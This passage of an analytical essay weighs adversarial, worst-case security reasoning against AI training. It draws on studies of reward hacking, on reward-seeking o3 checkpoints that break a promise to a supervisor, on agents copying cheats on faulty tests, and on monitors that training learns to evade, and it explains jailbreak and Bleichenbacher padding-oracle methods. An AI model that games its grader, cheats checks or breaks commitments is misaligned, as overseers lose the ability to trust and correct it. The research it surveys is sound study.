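The mistake is probably more common in conversation, where people give a single figure for the chance of doom without explaining how they reached it. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once gave hers as 15% and considered that optimistic. An outsider can't tell whether she had in mind an unstoppable AI, a strong but limited one, or a mixture of the two. Anyone who thinks Carlsmith's estimate assumes too powerful an AI can change the 40% and multiply again.

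## Whether AI training contains an adversary

A worst case is usually a poor forecast unless something is searching for it. Shlegeris distinguished such adversarial selection from training, which he didn't think was aimed at producing a harmful AI. If something in training does search for the cases in which a safeguard fails, we should expect the worst case. Otherwise, the risk depends on how often the safeguard fails.

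A hypothetical example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that one in every million actions open to an AI is harmful and gets past a safeguard. An AI that chose at random would do harm about once in a million choices. But suppose the AI compares many actions and picks the one that scores highest on some measure, and these harmful actions score higher than all the others. It will then do harm whenever its list includes even one of them. The last column shows the results if developers improve the safeguard to block nine-tenths of the harmful actions it used to miss.

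| Actions compared | Chance of harm | Chance of harm with the better safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 0.0001% | 0.00001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 10% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 63% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 99.995% |

The better safeguard makes the AI ten times safer if the AI chooses actions at random, but makes almost no difference if the AI compares 100 million actions before choosing.

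These figures are based on the assumption that harmful actions score highest. If the AI picks the cheapest plan, and harmful plans are no cheaper than others, the chance of harm stays at one in a million however many plans it compares. A search is dangerous when it tends to select harmful plans that the safeguard misses, which can happen without anybody intending harm.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, objected to using the security mindset for AI training in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He considers computer security unusual because defenders face attackers who study a defence and adapt to it. People in most fields have no such opponent and manage without a security mindset. One of his examples is child-rearing, which he regards as an important parallel to AI training. He thinks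 a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values.

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model according to fixed mathematical rules. Pope argues that these rules are not "thinking back". People may attack an AI after its release, but the rules have no awareness of the developers and no goal of defeating them.

Pope accepts that a misaligned AI, once it exists, would reason against its developers, who would then need a security mindset. His objection concerns the earlier stage, when developers are trying not to create one, and he thinks researchers have made enormous progress at that stage. For example, a language model trained on little text tends to learn superficial patterns from the examples people give it, while one trained on much more tends to learn the grammatical rule they had in mind.

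One reader replied to the point about children that parents childproof their homes even though toddlers mean no harm. The same reader agreed that training is neutral, but described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well on the developers' data and objective. In this reader's view, the developers' choice of data and objective largely determines whether the search ends in an adversary, and most choices would lead to a misaligned AI. Pope and this reader agree about how training works but disagree about how many of the programs that score well are misaligned, which worst-case reasoning can't determine.

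### Optimization without an enemy

Yudkowsky's own argument was more about optimization than hostility, and Garrabrant gave it a mathematical form in *Optimization Amplifies*. If you draw ten numbers at random between 0 and 1 and keep the one farthest from 0.499, it will be above 0.499 about 51% of the time. If you draw 5,000, the number you keep will almost certainly be very close to 1. But if you keep the one farthest from 0.501 instead, it will almost certainly be very close to 0. A change of 0.002 in the target therefore hardly affects weak optimization but reverses the result of strong optimization.

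The worry is that developers reward something slightly different from what they want. Garrabrant suggests, as a rough approximation, that scientists are good at distinguishing a probability of 0.01% from 99.99%, and mathematicians at distinguishing 99.99% from 100%. The mathematicians' skill matters much more under strong optimization. This helps explain why researchers at MIRI are unhappy with safeguards that work nearly always. The distinction doesn't show how strongly training optimizes, or whether the small errors in its target lead towards harm.

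In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Ben Pace (2019) worries mainly about what training produces. He extends a comparison by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who often says that bridge builders see keeping a bridge up as an ordinary part of their job. Pace imagines a bridge that, if its builders get it slightly wrong, searches for its own weak points and hides them until it can collapse all at once.

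He also compares AI developers to prison guards who have prisoners do maintenance work. If the guards start watching one building, they can reward good work there and punish plotting. The prisoners may become more useful, but those who were digging a tunnel in that building can dig in the next one instead. Likewise, developers who learn to understand part of a neural network could get better work from it without becoming any safer. But the prisoners already want to escape, so the example fits the misaligned AI that Pope conceded would be an adversary and doesn't show that training will produce one.

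For that step, Pace relies on Christiano, who argued that training keeps whatever scores well. An AI that wants influence would score well too, because doing its job well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would come across such an AI.

In the discussion below Pace's essay, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that developers can try to avoid creating a powerful adversary. They may need to detect one very reliably as it emerges, but until then nothing strong is working against the detector. Shah concluded that developers need very low failure rates in a setting where nothing is optimizing against them. This is still demanding, because if developers train a thousand AIs and each has a 1% chance of becoming a dangerous adversary, at least one almost certainly will. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance that at least one will is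 about 0.1%. Shah also assumed that AI would improve gradually, and said he would be much less optimistic if it improved in a sudden jump.

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that the adversarial pressure in AI training comes from learning itself. It cites an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected populations of insects for low numbers of adults. Some populations became less fertile, as one might have hoped, but others took longer to develop or ate more of their own eggs and larvae. All of these changes kept the number of adults low, so Wade had selected for all of them, even though evolution was not opposing him.

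The essay then considers assumptions that developers rely on, such as that a model trained only to predict text won't learn to plan far ahead. If such an assumption is false, a better learner is more likely to discover what the developers hoped it wouldn't. The developers would therefore prefer a weaker learner, and the essay treats this conflict as adversarial. A commenter objected that a nuclear reactor built on a false assumption can fail without understanding anything, and that an AI might notice a false assumption and do nothing about it.

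The commenter is right that the conflict doesn't require an adversary. A driver with bad brakes would prefer a weaker engine, even though the engine isn't working against the driver. The essay still gives a good reason to check assumptions more carefully as AI gets better at learning, but it doesn't estimate how many of them are false.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR AI, offers a more useful test. It describes a main AI and a "helper", such as a second system that scores the main AI's work. The main AI is more likely to exploit the helper's mistakes if the helper supplies the training signal, or if the main AI understands its own situation. The danger is smaller when the main AI is trained toward a goal largely independent of the helper's output, for instance when the helper only inspects the network for signs of trouble.

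By this test, developers can expose a monitor to adversarial selection just by using its verdicts in training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Training is then a search for ways around a safeguard, even though it is only a procedure for raising scores. Pope's description of training is accurate, but it doesn't rule this out.

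### How a rare trait becomes common

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this can spread traits that nobody rewarded. They derive the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, it reduces to

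change in the trait's average level = Cov(*w*, *s*),

where *s* is the amount of the trait in an answer, and *w* is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to gain probability. The trait then becomes more common, whether or not it had anything to do with the high scores.

In one experiment, a small language model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a later test. This happened without anything searching for a weakness, because agreeing with the user had often coincided with being correct during training.

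Suppose a trait appears in one answer in a million, and each training step multiplies its odds by 1.1. It will be in half of all answers after 145 steps and in more than 99% after 200. But as Soubki and colleagues point out, a trait that is completely absent can't grow, and the model learns only from the answers it gives during training. Each of their runs used 12,800 answers, so a one-in-a-million trait would probably never have come up. A longer run would give it more chances to appear.

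Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij, Shlegeris and colleagues, provides a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, which studies such pressures in a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Seeking reward can help with any task, since every task has a reward.

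A simplified calculation shows why variety in training tasks could matter. Suppose each training step multiplies a strategy's odds by 1.1 whenever the strategy helps with the current task. If developers spend 200 steps on one task, the odds of a trick that works only there and of a general habit of seeking reward both grow by a factor of about 190 million, so whichever was more likely at the start remains more likely. If they divide the 200 steps evenly across 20 tasks, the trick's odds grow by a factor of only 2.6, while the habit's still grow by 190 million. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very improbable at first.

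This is selection, but it is not yet a search for ways around a safeguard. Honesty would spread the same way if it scored well on every task. But a model that seeks reward has to track whatever assigns the reward, including the mistakes it makes, so training without an adversary could still produce a model that behaves somewhat like one.

### Models that side with their grader

Researchers can't easily tell whether a model seeks reward, because a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and another party, such as the model's users or OpenAI's leadership,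 preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The more the copies' code differed, with each favoring the style the grader supposedly preferred, the more the model was seeking reward.

They applied this to four successive versions of OpenAI's model o3, taken from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The models' choices between the other parties changed comparatively little, which suggests that the training had not just made them more responsive to authority in general.

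In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The researchers taught the model either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
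|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This is the closest of the recent results to a search against a safeguard. Developers use graders to check whether a model is doing what they want, and the late version acted on its beliefs about the grader even when those conflicted with what its developers wanted. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model could also do well on a safety test just because it had worked out what the test rewards.

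The late version is still far from an adversary of unlimited power. It kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so developers who can reward honesty still have a lot of influence over it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward on the current episode, which is a much narrower aim than taking over the world. But Højmark and colleagues can't distinguish such a model from one that pleases its grader to protect some longer-term goal. The second kind would be far more dangerous, because it might stop behaving well once the grader no longer had power over it.

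The effect may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a blogger called vigji tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the result for o3, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

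### Cheating that spreads between agents

A rare failure can also become common because AIs copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and were instructed not to cheat. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams, where they could see their teammates' earlier submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

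Catching the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat still cheated, even though the record nearly always marked the cheat they saw as rejected. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

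Most of this cheating is imitation rather than a search for weaknesses. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and no training took place during them. The closest thing to a search came from single agents that had seen no cheating. When Vaid told them that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't told.

The experiments matter for forecasting even without an adversary, because a developer who tested agents one at a time would have found little cheating and underestimated the rate in teams. If each of 256 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of cheating without an example to copy, the chance that at least one does is about 23%, and other agents can then copy it.

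But these agents were weak adversaries. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after an honest agent posted a warning and to 2 after a second warning. A determined adversary wouldn't stop because of a warning. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

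### When real attackers probe a model

Whatever happens in training, a released model faces people who try to make it fail. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, has spent years breaking defences for machine learning models, and he describes the experience in FAR AI's *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. The field grew out of the discovery that changing a picture too slightly for people to notice can make an image classifier give almost any answer. In Carlini's example, a model recognises a cat with 88% confidence, but after such a change it labels the cat guacamole with 99% confidence.

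Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on this problem in ten years and, in Carlini's view, made very limited progress. One defence, published at a leading security conference, had about 92% accuracy on ordinary pictures, but only 5% when Carlini attacked it. To answer the objection that he was choosing weak papers, he also looked at the best defences. They had seemed to be improving steadily in 2020, but improved very little over the next four years.

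These attacks usually rely on gradient descent, the same step-by-step procedure used in training. In training, it adjusts the model to reduce errors, while in an attack it adjusts the picture to make an error more likely. The procedure doesn't think like an opponent in either case, so Pope's observation about training can be right even if the procedure is very effective at finding failures. Attackers aim it at those failures deliberately, but developers may do something similar by accident when they train a model against a fallible grader.

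Carlini recommends attacks as a way to estimate the worst case, even for people who aren't worried about attackers. If someone trying to make a model deceive its users can't do it, the model is unlikely to start deceiving them by chance. Cryptographers similarly reason that a system that resists a strong attacker will also resist weaker ones. But a successful attack doesn't show that the same failure is likely to happen by chance. For example, an attacker can alter a photo of a cat so that an image classifier labels it guacamole, but that error doesn't happen by accident.

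The attackers were researchers who could make only small changes to a picture, though they had complete access to the model. A designer therefore doesn't need to imagine a superintelligence to justify planning for a strong attacker, because people have been strong enough. Yet Carlini suspects that researchers may have made the problem too hard by giving the attacker so much access. He advises alignment researchers to avoid any problem that requires solving this one first. They would also find it harder to measure their progress. Carlini can tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier works, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to do the same for a language model.

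## What the record of computer security shows

Cryptographers assumed very capable attackers long before anyone worried about superintelligence, so we can check how those assumptions turned out. In one famous case, an attacker that many engineers had dismissed as unrealistic turned out to be real. But the related belief that attackers will use every opening is a poor prediction of what happens to most people.

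### An attacker who gets help with decryption

In the security game, the attacker has to guess which of two messages the referee encrypted. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker may also ask the referee to decrypt other ciphertexts. Moni Naor and Moti Yung defined a version in 1990 in which these requests end before the attacker receives the encrypted message. A year later, Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon let the requests continue afterwards, for every ciphertext except that one. A cipher that withstands their version has chosen-ciphertext security.

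This standard is demanding enough that RSA, a widely used public-key system, fails it in its plain form. RSA turns a message into a number and encrypts that number. Its arithmetic lets anyone double the hidden number without decrypting it. An attacker can therefore always win the game by doubling the number, asking for the decryption of the result, and halving the answer.

Many people thought this attacker was only of theoretical interest. It seemed absurd that a real system would decrypt whatever a stranger sent it and return the results, and the early ciphers that provably resisted the attack were too slow to use.

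### Bleichenbacher's million questions

In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher, a cryptographer at Bell Labs, showed that ordinary web servers already gave strangers some of this help. The servers followed a standard called PKCS #1, which requires a message to begin with two particular bytes before RSA encrypts it. If a decrypted message began differently, the server often replied with an error. Anyone who sent the server a ciphertext could therefore learn whether the decrypted number began correctly.

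Bleichenbacher's attack works like this:

1. The attacker records a ciphertext that contains the secret for somebody's web session.
2. The attacker multiplies the hidden number by some multiplier, without decrypting it, and sends the result to the server.
3. If the server reports an error, the attacker tries another multiplier.
4. If it doesn't, the product must lie in the narrow range of numbers that begin correctly. The attacker works out which secrets fit, and repeats the process until only one is left.

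A toy version shows why this works. RSA keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large public number, which here is 1,007. Suppose correctly formatted numbers run from 20 to 29 and the secret is 26. The attacker tries the multipliers 2, 3, 4 and so on, and gets errors until 117, which succeeds because 26 × 117 is 3,042, which leaves a remainder of 21. Of the ten possible secrets, only 26 gives a remainder between 20 and 29 when multiplied by 117, so the attacker has found the secret after 116 queries.

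With keys of realistic size, each successful query only narrows the range of possible messages. Bleichenbacher needed between 300,000 and 2 million queries in his tests, and the method became known as the million message attack. The real attacker needed only a yes or no answer to each query, while the attacker in the game gets complete decryptions.

The designers of the web's encryption protocol kept the old format and told servers to hide the error by carrying on with a random secret. This worked only if every server hid its failures perfectly, and many did not. In 2003, Vlastimil Klíma, Ondrej Pokorný and Tomáš Rosa found that some servers leaked the same information when they checked a version number. In 2016, the DROWN attack exploited servers that still supported an obsolete protocol, and its discoverers estimated that a third of secure websites were vulnerable. A year later, Hanno Böck,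 Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found that versions of the original attack still worked on almost a third of the 100 most popular domains. They demonstrated this by signing a message with Facebook's private key. The protocol dropped this use of RSA in 2018.

A cipher with chosen-ciphertext security would have prevented much of this, but not all. In 2001, James Manger showed that carelessly written software for the format meant to replace the old one could leak a similar fact, letting an attacker succeed with about a thousand queries. As in Yudkowsky's story of the password checker, the leak was outside the cipher that the proof covered.

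It was a mistake to ignore the attacker just because nobody had seen one. However, the case is famous because the pessimists were right, and nobody keeps a list of assumed attackers who never appeared. The assumption was also quite specific, since it gave the attacker access to a decryption service but not the key.

### Why most people go unharmed

A common rule in computer security is that a defender must block every attack, because an attacker needs only one opening. Almost nobody manages this, so if attackers used every opening, almost everybody would be a victim. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why most internet users still get through each year apparently unharmed.

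Their answer is that most attackers want money and attack people in bulk, so an attack has to pay on average. In a simplified form of their model, the expected profit from attacking *N* people is

*N* × *p* × *g* − *C*,

where *p* is the share of people on whom the attack works, *g* is the average gain from each of them, and *C* is the total cost. Banks reduce the gain when they detect fraud, and rival criminals reduce it further when they go after the same accounts.

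One of Florêncio and Herley's examples is a person whose bank password is their dog's name. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in a hundred does this and that each such account yields $100. The attacker gains an average of $1 per person attacked. If it takes ten minutes to find out a dog's name, at a wage of $7.25 an hour, the attacker's time costs about $1.21 per person. An attack on a million people would bring in $1 million and cost about $1.21 million, so it would lose money even though ten thousand of them use their dog's name as a password.

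Florêncio and Herley call this a "sum-of-effort" defence, because the attacker's profit depends on everybody's combined precautions. Careless people benefit from the care of others. If half the population used their dog's name as a password, finding out the names would be very profitable.

A companion paper by Herley, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compares attacks that cost almost the same however many people they reach with attacks that take work for each victim. Roitzsch's slides on the paper, *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010), give the example of a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, an attacker who spent an hour on each victim at the minimum wage could reach 386 people for the same money, and would have to earn about 900,000 times as much per target to do as well. Such attackers therefore need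 visibly rich victims, so a bank should expect a determined attacker even though most of its customers needn't.

This explanation depends on the cost of an attack, which AI can reduce. If an AI agent could find a dog's name for one cent, attacking a million people would cost $10,000 and still bring in $1 million. All 10,000 people with the bad password would become worth robbing at the same time, even though they had changed nothing. Florêncio and Herley's model explains why people were safe in 2011, but it does not guarantee that they will stay safe.

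Crime figures since then are hard to interpret. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 314,000 complaints in 2011, with reported losses of $485 million. In 2024 it received about 860,000, with losses of $16.6 billion. Complaints had not quite tripled and amounted to about one for every 400 Americans, but losses were 34 times as high. This would fit with criminals getting better at finding lucrative targets, though victims may also have become more willing to report large losses. The figures also predate the most capable AI agents. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier writes that people often ask him whether attackers or defenders are winning online, and that he can give only a "hand-wavy answer". He welcomes a new framework by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain for tracking the balance with data that companies already publish.

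The economics that protects ordinary users would do little to protect an AI developer from its own AI. A misaligned AI trying to escape has one very valuable target and might not care about money. If it could run as many copies as Karnofsky imagines, it could also carry out attacks that take hours of work per victim. Assuming a determined attacker is more reasonable for such an AI than for somebody's email account, but the assumption still needs an argument about that particular AI.

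### Precautions that no evidence can remove

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains why people keep precautions against possible attacks even if most of those attacks never happen. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because somebody might still break into it later.

Suppose an expert claims that a secure password must have more than six characters. To refute this, you would have to produce a shorter password that is secure, and you can't show that any password is secure. Herley says he used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but the expert can reply that Herley has been lucky so far.

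A claim that some precaution is *enough* is much easier to test, since one break-in refutes it. Evidence can therefore lead people to add precautions but never to remove them. Herley calls this a ratchet, and finds the same asymmetry in threat models. If a designer wrongly assumes that attackers can't solve a certain mathematical problem, a successful attack will expose the error. But nothing will expose the error of assuming that attackers can steal the file of hashed passwords when none ever could.

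The precautions can accumulate until nobody can follow them all. Herley's slides, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), consider two standard rules together, that passwords should be random and strong and that they should never be reused. Someone with 100 accounts would have to memorise 100 random passwords and which account each belongs to. At a modest strength of 40 bits per password, that means memorising 4,524 random bits, which is like learning 1,361 digits of pi.

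Herley's argument applies to one common use of the omnipotence test, the claim that an AI *must* pass it to be safe. If an AI failed the test and then served people well for fifty years, someone who believes this claim could still say that the AI never had the opportunity to do harm. No record of good behaviour could refute the claim, and its defenders could keep adding requirements until no design met them all.

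Yudkowsky can still recommend the test as a rule for programmers, which we can judge by the resources it takes and the flaws it helps them find. But we will never learn from experience that the rule is too strict, so its supporters need another way to decide when it is. People who want to make a prediction can avoid Herley's objection by adding a date. For example, "An AI that fails this test will cause a disaster within ten years of its release" could turn out to be false.

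Herley's standard suits AI only up to a point. A retailer can try a weaker password rule for a year, count the stolen accounts and restore the old rule. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) accepts that security has no final proof and suggests that claims about it should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. People can improve their claims this way only if they survive the counterexamples.

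### Mossad, and attackers nobody had met

In *This World of Ours* (2014), James Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, made fun of his colleagues' threat models by dividing adversaries into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and everyone else. He wrote that a good password and a habit of ignoring strange emails will probably protect you from everyone else, but that if your adversary is Mossad, you will die whatever you do, because encrypting your connection won't stop it from replacing your phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium.

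Mickens's joke resembles Yudkowsky's view that security against a superintelligence is impossible to achieve. But AI developers can try to avoid creating their opponent, an option that Mossad's targets don't have.

The joke works less well for an agency with millions of targets. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency was collecting communications in bulk. Encryption can make surveillance on that scale too expensive, even if it may not protect a person whom an agency really wants to watch. Many attackers also fall between a spammer and Mossad in ability, and AI is making some of them more capable. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) recounts how Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude in September 2026 to adapt existing software and factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in ten days. But Weis worked at Anthropic, and the job took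 more computing power than most criminals have. It used about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to running some 1,100 chips for all ten days.

Cryptographers' formal definitions can also include attackers who could never exist in practice. A hash function turns inputs of any length into short strings, so some two inputs must share the same hash. A short program that prints such a pair must therefore exist, even if nobody ever finds the pair. If security is defined as the absence of any fast attack, known or unknown, this program counts as a successful attack. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2012) shows that the standard definitions have a flaw of this kind. People often conjecture that popular ciphers have a security level of 2¹²⁸ under these definitions, but the actual level is far lower. This criticism is a narrower version of the omnipotence charge, and it comes from cryptographers who want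 to repair the definitions.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues made a related criticism of machine learning research on altered pictures, the field in which Carlini later found so little progress. They argued that papers proposing defences had mostly studied abstract games with no connection to a specific security concern. For example, researchers worried that someone could make a self-driving car misread a stop sign by altering it too subtly for people to notice, even though a vandal could just knock the sign over.

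The assumed attacker often had complete knowledge of the model, which real attackers may lack, but could make only tiny changes to the input, a limit real attackers seldom face. A defence against this attacker might therefore give no protection against one using cruder methods. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to keep assuming attackers, but to state a specific threat model in each paper.

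Since 2018, people attacking AI systems have become easy to find. They routinely write jailbreaks for chatbots, and some hide instructions in web pages for AI agents to read. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues adapted search methods from the image research to language models and found strings of odd-looking text that made several commercial chatbots answer harmful requests. The older research did prove useful, but against attackers who don't bother to keep their changes invisible, as Gilmer and colleagues had said.

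### Did the margins hold in 2026?

RSA is secure only while nobody can factor the public key, a large number made by multiplying two primes. By 2003, cryptographers had estimated that a $10 million machine could do the main part of this work for a 1024-bit key in under a year. The US standards agency NIST stopped allowing new signatures with such keys after 2013, and most users moved to 2048 bits. Nobody has ever publicly factored a 1024-bit RSA key.

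In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had made old 1024-bit RSA keys easier to attack in two ways. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

In one signature-forging attack, the attacker gets a signing device to sign about four billion chosen numbers and can then forge a signature that the device never made, without learning the key. This is much like a chosen-ciphertext attack, with signing in place of decryption. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that another group had carried out the attack in September using 1,380 core-years (years of work by a single processor core). DeepMind's two agents repeated it in under four days using 391 core-years. They wrote about 33,500 lines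 of code, and most of the saving came from better programming rather than new mathematics. They used a software imitation of the signing device, whereas the September group had attacked real hardware.

Factoring the same key directly would take 500,000 to a million core-years, so the forgery takes less than a thousandth of the computation. Key length matters less to an attacker who can get a device to sign almost anything. If the device hashes each message itself before signing, this attack doesn't apply.

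DeepMind's other result is a method for factoring many 1024-bit keys together. After preparation that takes about as much work as breaking one key, each further key would take about 30 times less work. This figure comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has yet run the method.

By NIST's estimates, a 2048-bit key is 2³² times harder to break than a 1024-bit one, or about four billion times. A 30-fold saving, if it also applied to the longer keys, would remove about five of those 32 doublings. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) says that September's attack lowers the estimated security of longer keys in some uses, so the margin has shrunk a little, but it was still clearly worth having. People who moved to 2048 bits more than ten years ago didn't have to hurry when these results came out, and the longer keys had been only a small burden.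 The early warnings would have looked wrong for two decades if people had read them as forecasts that someone would soon break 1024-bit keys.

A security margin protects only against improvements in attacks that are smaller than the margin. In July 2026, Anthropic reported an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard for use once quantum computers arrive. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the weakness in about 60 hours, working largely on its own. The attack roughly halves the effective key length, so a few extra bits of key would not have saved HAWK. For the smallest test version, the work fell from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a 67-million-fold reduction. The designers withdrew the scheme. This is some evidence for the forecast that AI will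 find shortcuts people have missed.

More such results may be on the way. On 2 December, US agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but said there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). According to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026), unpublished findings from OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warning. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

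The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers, has examined a separate set of results from Anthropic on the mathematics behind NIST's newest standards. The new attack needs a large quantum computer and far more computation than attacks that were already impractical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) nevertheless advises users to choose the highest security level each application can support. It also encourages them to combine schemes based on different kinds of mathematics, so that an attacker who breaks one still has to break the other.

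## Worst cases read as forecasts in other fields

Few people outside cryptography hear about the attackers that cryptographers assume. But nuclear engineers, pandemic planners and climate scientists have published worst cases as numbers of deaths or degrees of warming, and politicians, journalists and sometimes other scientists have treated those figures as forecasts.

### A reactor accident with no usable probability

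In 1957, the US Congress was preparing the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident. A congressional committee wanted to know how much damage an accident could do. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the damage in a report known as WASH-740, written for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

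The Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical possibilities and consequences of major accidents in large nuclear power plants* (1957) assumed that a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and that the emergency cooling and the containment building then also failed. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* gives the result as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The 1957 report's subtitle calls the assumed accidents "theoretically possible but highly improbable".

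The AEC asked experts how likely such an accident was. Their answers ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year, and the AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. If a hundred reactors ran for forty years, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 4% at the highest estimate and one in 250,000 at the lowest.

Readers therefore had a precise death toll but almost no idea how much to worry about it. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* describes considerable public concern and protests against nuclear power after the report came out. The protests don't prove that people misread the report, since someone can reasonably object to the risk of a catastrophe nearby without expecting one.

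When the AEC updated the study in 1965 for bigger reactors, the estimate rose to 45,000 deaths. According to WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, the AEC hid this result for eight years because it feared more opposition to new reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists forced its release in 1973 with a freedom of information request. The secrecy gave people a good reason to distrust the AEC's assurance that such accidents were improbable.

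### Accidents that a plant must withstand

Engineers can design for a severe accident without knowing its probability. A design basis accident is one that a nuclear plant must withstand without endangering the public, whatever its likelihood. In the standard example, the largest pipe in the cooling system snaps in two and water pours out of both ends. The designer must also assume that the plant loses its outside power supply and that one piece of safety equipment fails. Under US rules, the emergency cooling must still keep the fuel's metal casing below about 1,200 °C.

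A design-basis accident is much like a threat model, because it specifies what goes wrong and what doesn't. The accident in WASH-740 falls outside the design basis because the emergency cooling and the containment both fail. An engineer can check whether a plant survives a broken pipe without anyone having to argue about how often such pipes break.

Deciding where the limits lie still takes a rough forecast. The owners of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had prepared it for a tsunami of about six metres. The one that struck in 2011 was around fourteen metres high at the plant and flooded nearly all the emergency generators.

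A limit can also be extreme in one respect and fail to cover something milder. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cooling water escaped through a small valve that had stuck open. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The designers had prepared for the largest possible leak, but a small leak poses a different danger because it can fool the operators. The cryptographer's argument that a design which stops a strong attacker also stops weaker ones fails here for the same reason it failed with the password checker.

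### Probabilities that were too confident

WASH-1400, a 1975 study led by MIT professor Norman Rasmussen, identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk four years before Three Mile Island. His team drew fault trees, diagrams that start with an accident and trace back the combinations of failures that could cause it. They then estimated how often each pump, valve or operator fails and combined the figures into a probability for the whole accident. So trying to estimate probabilities also helped people understand what to design against.

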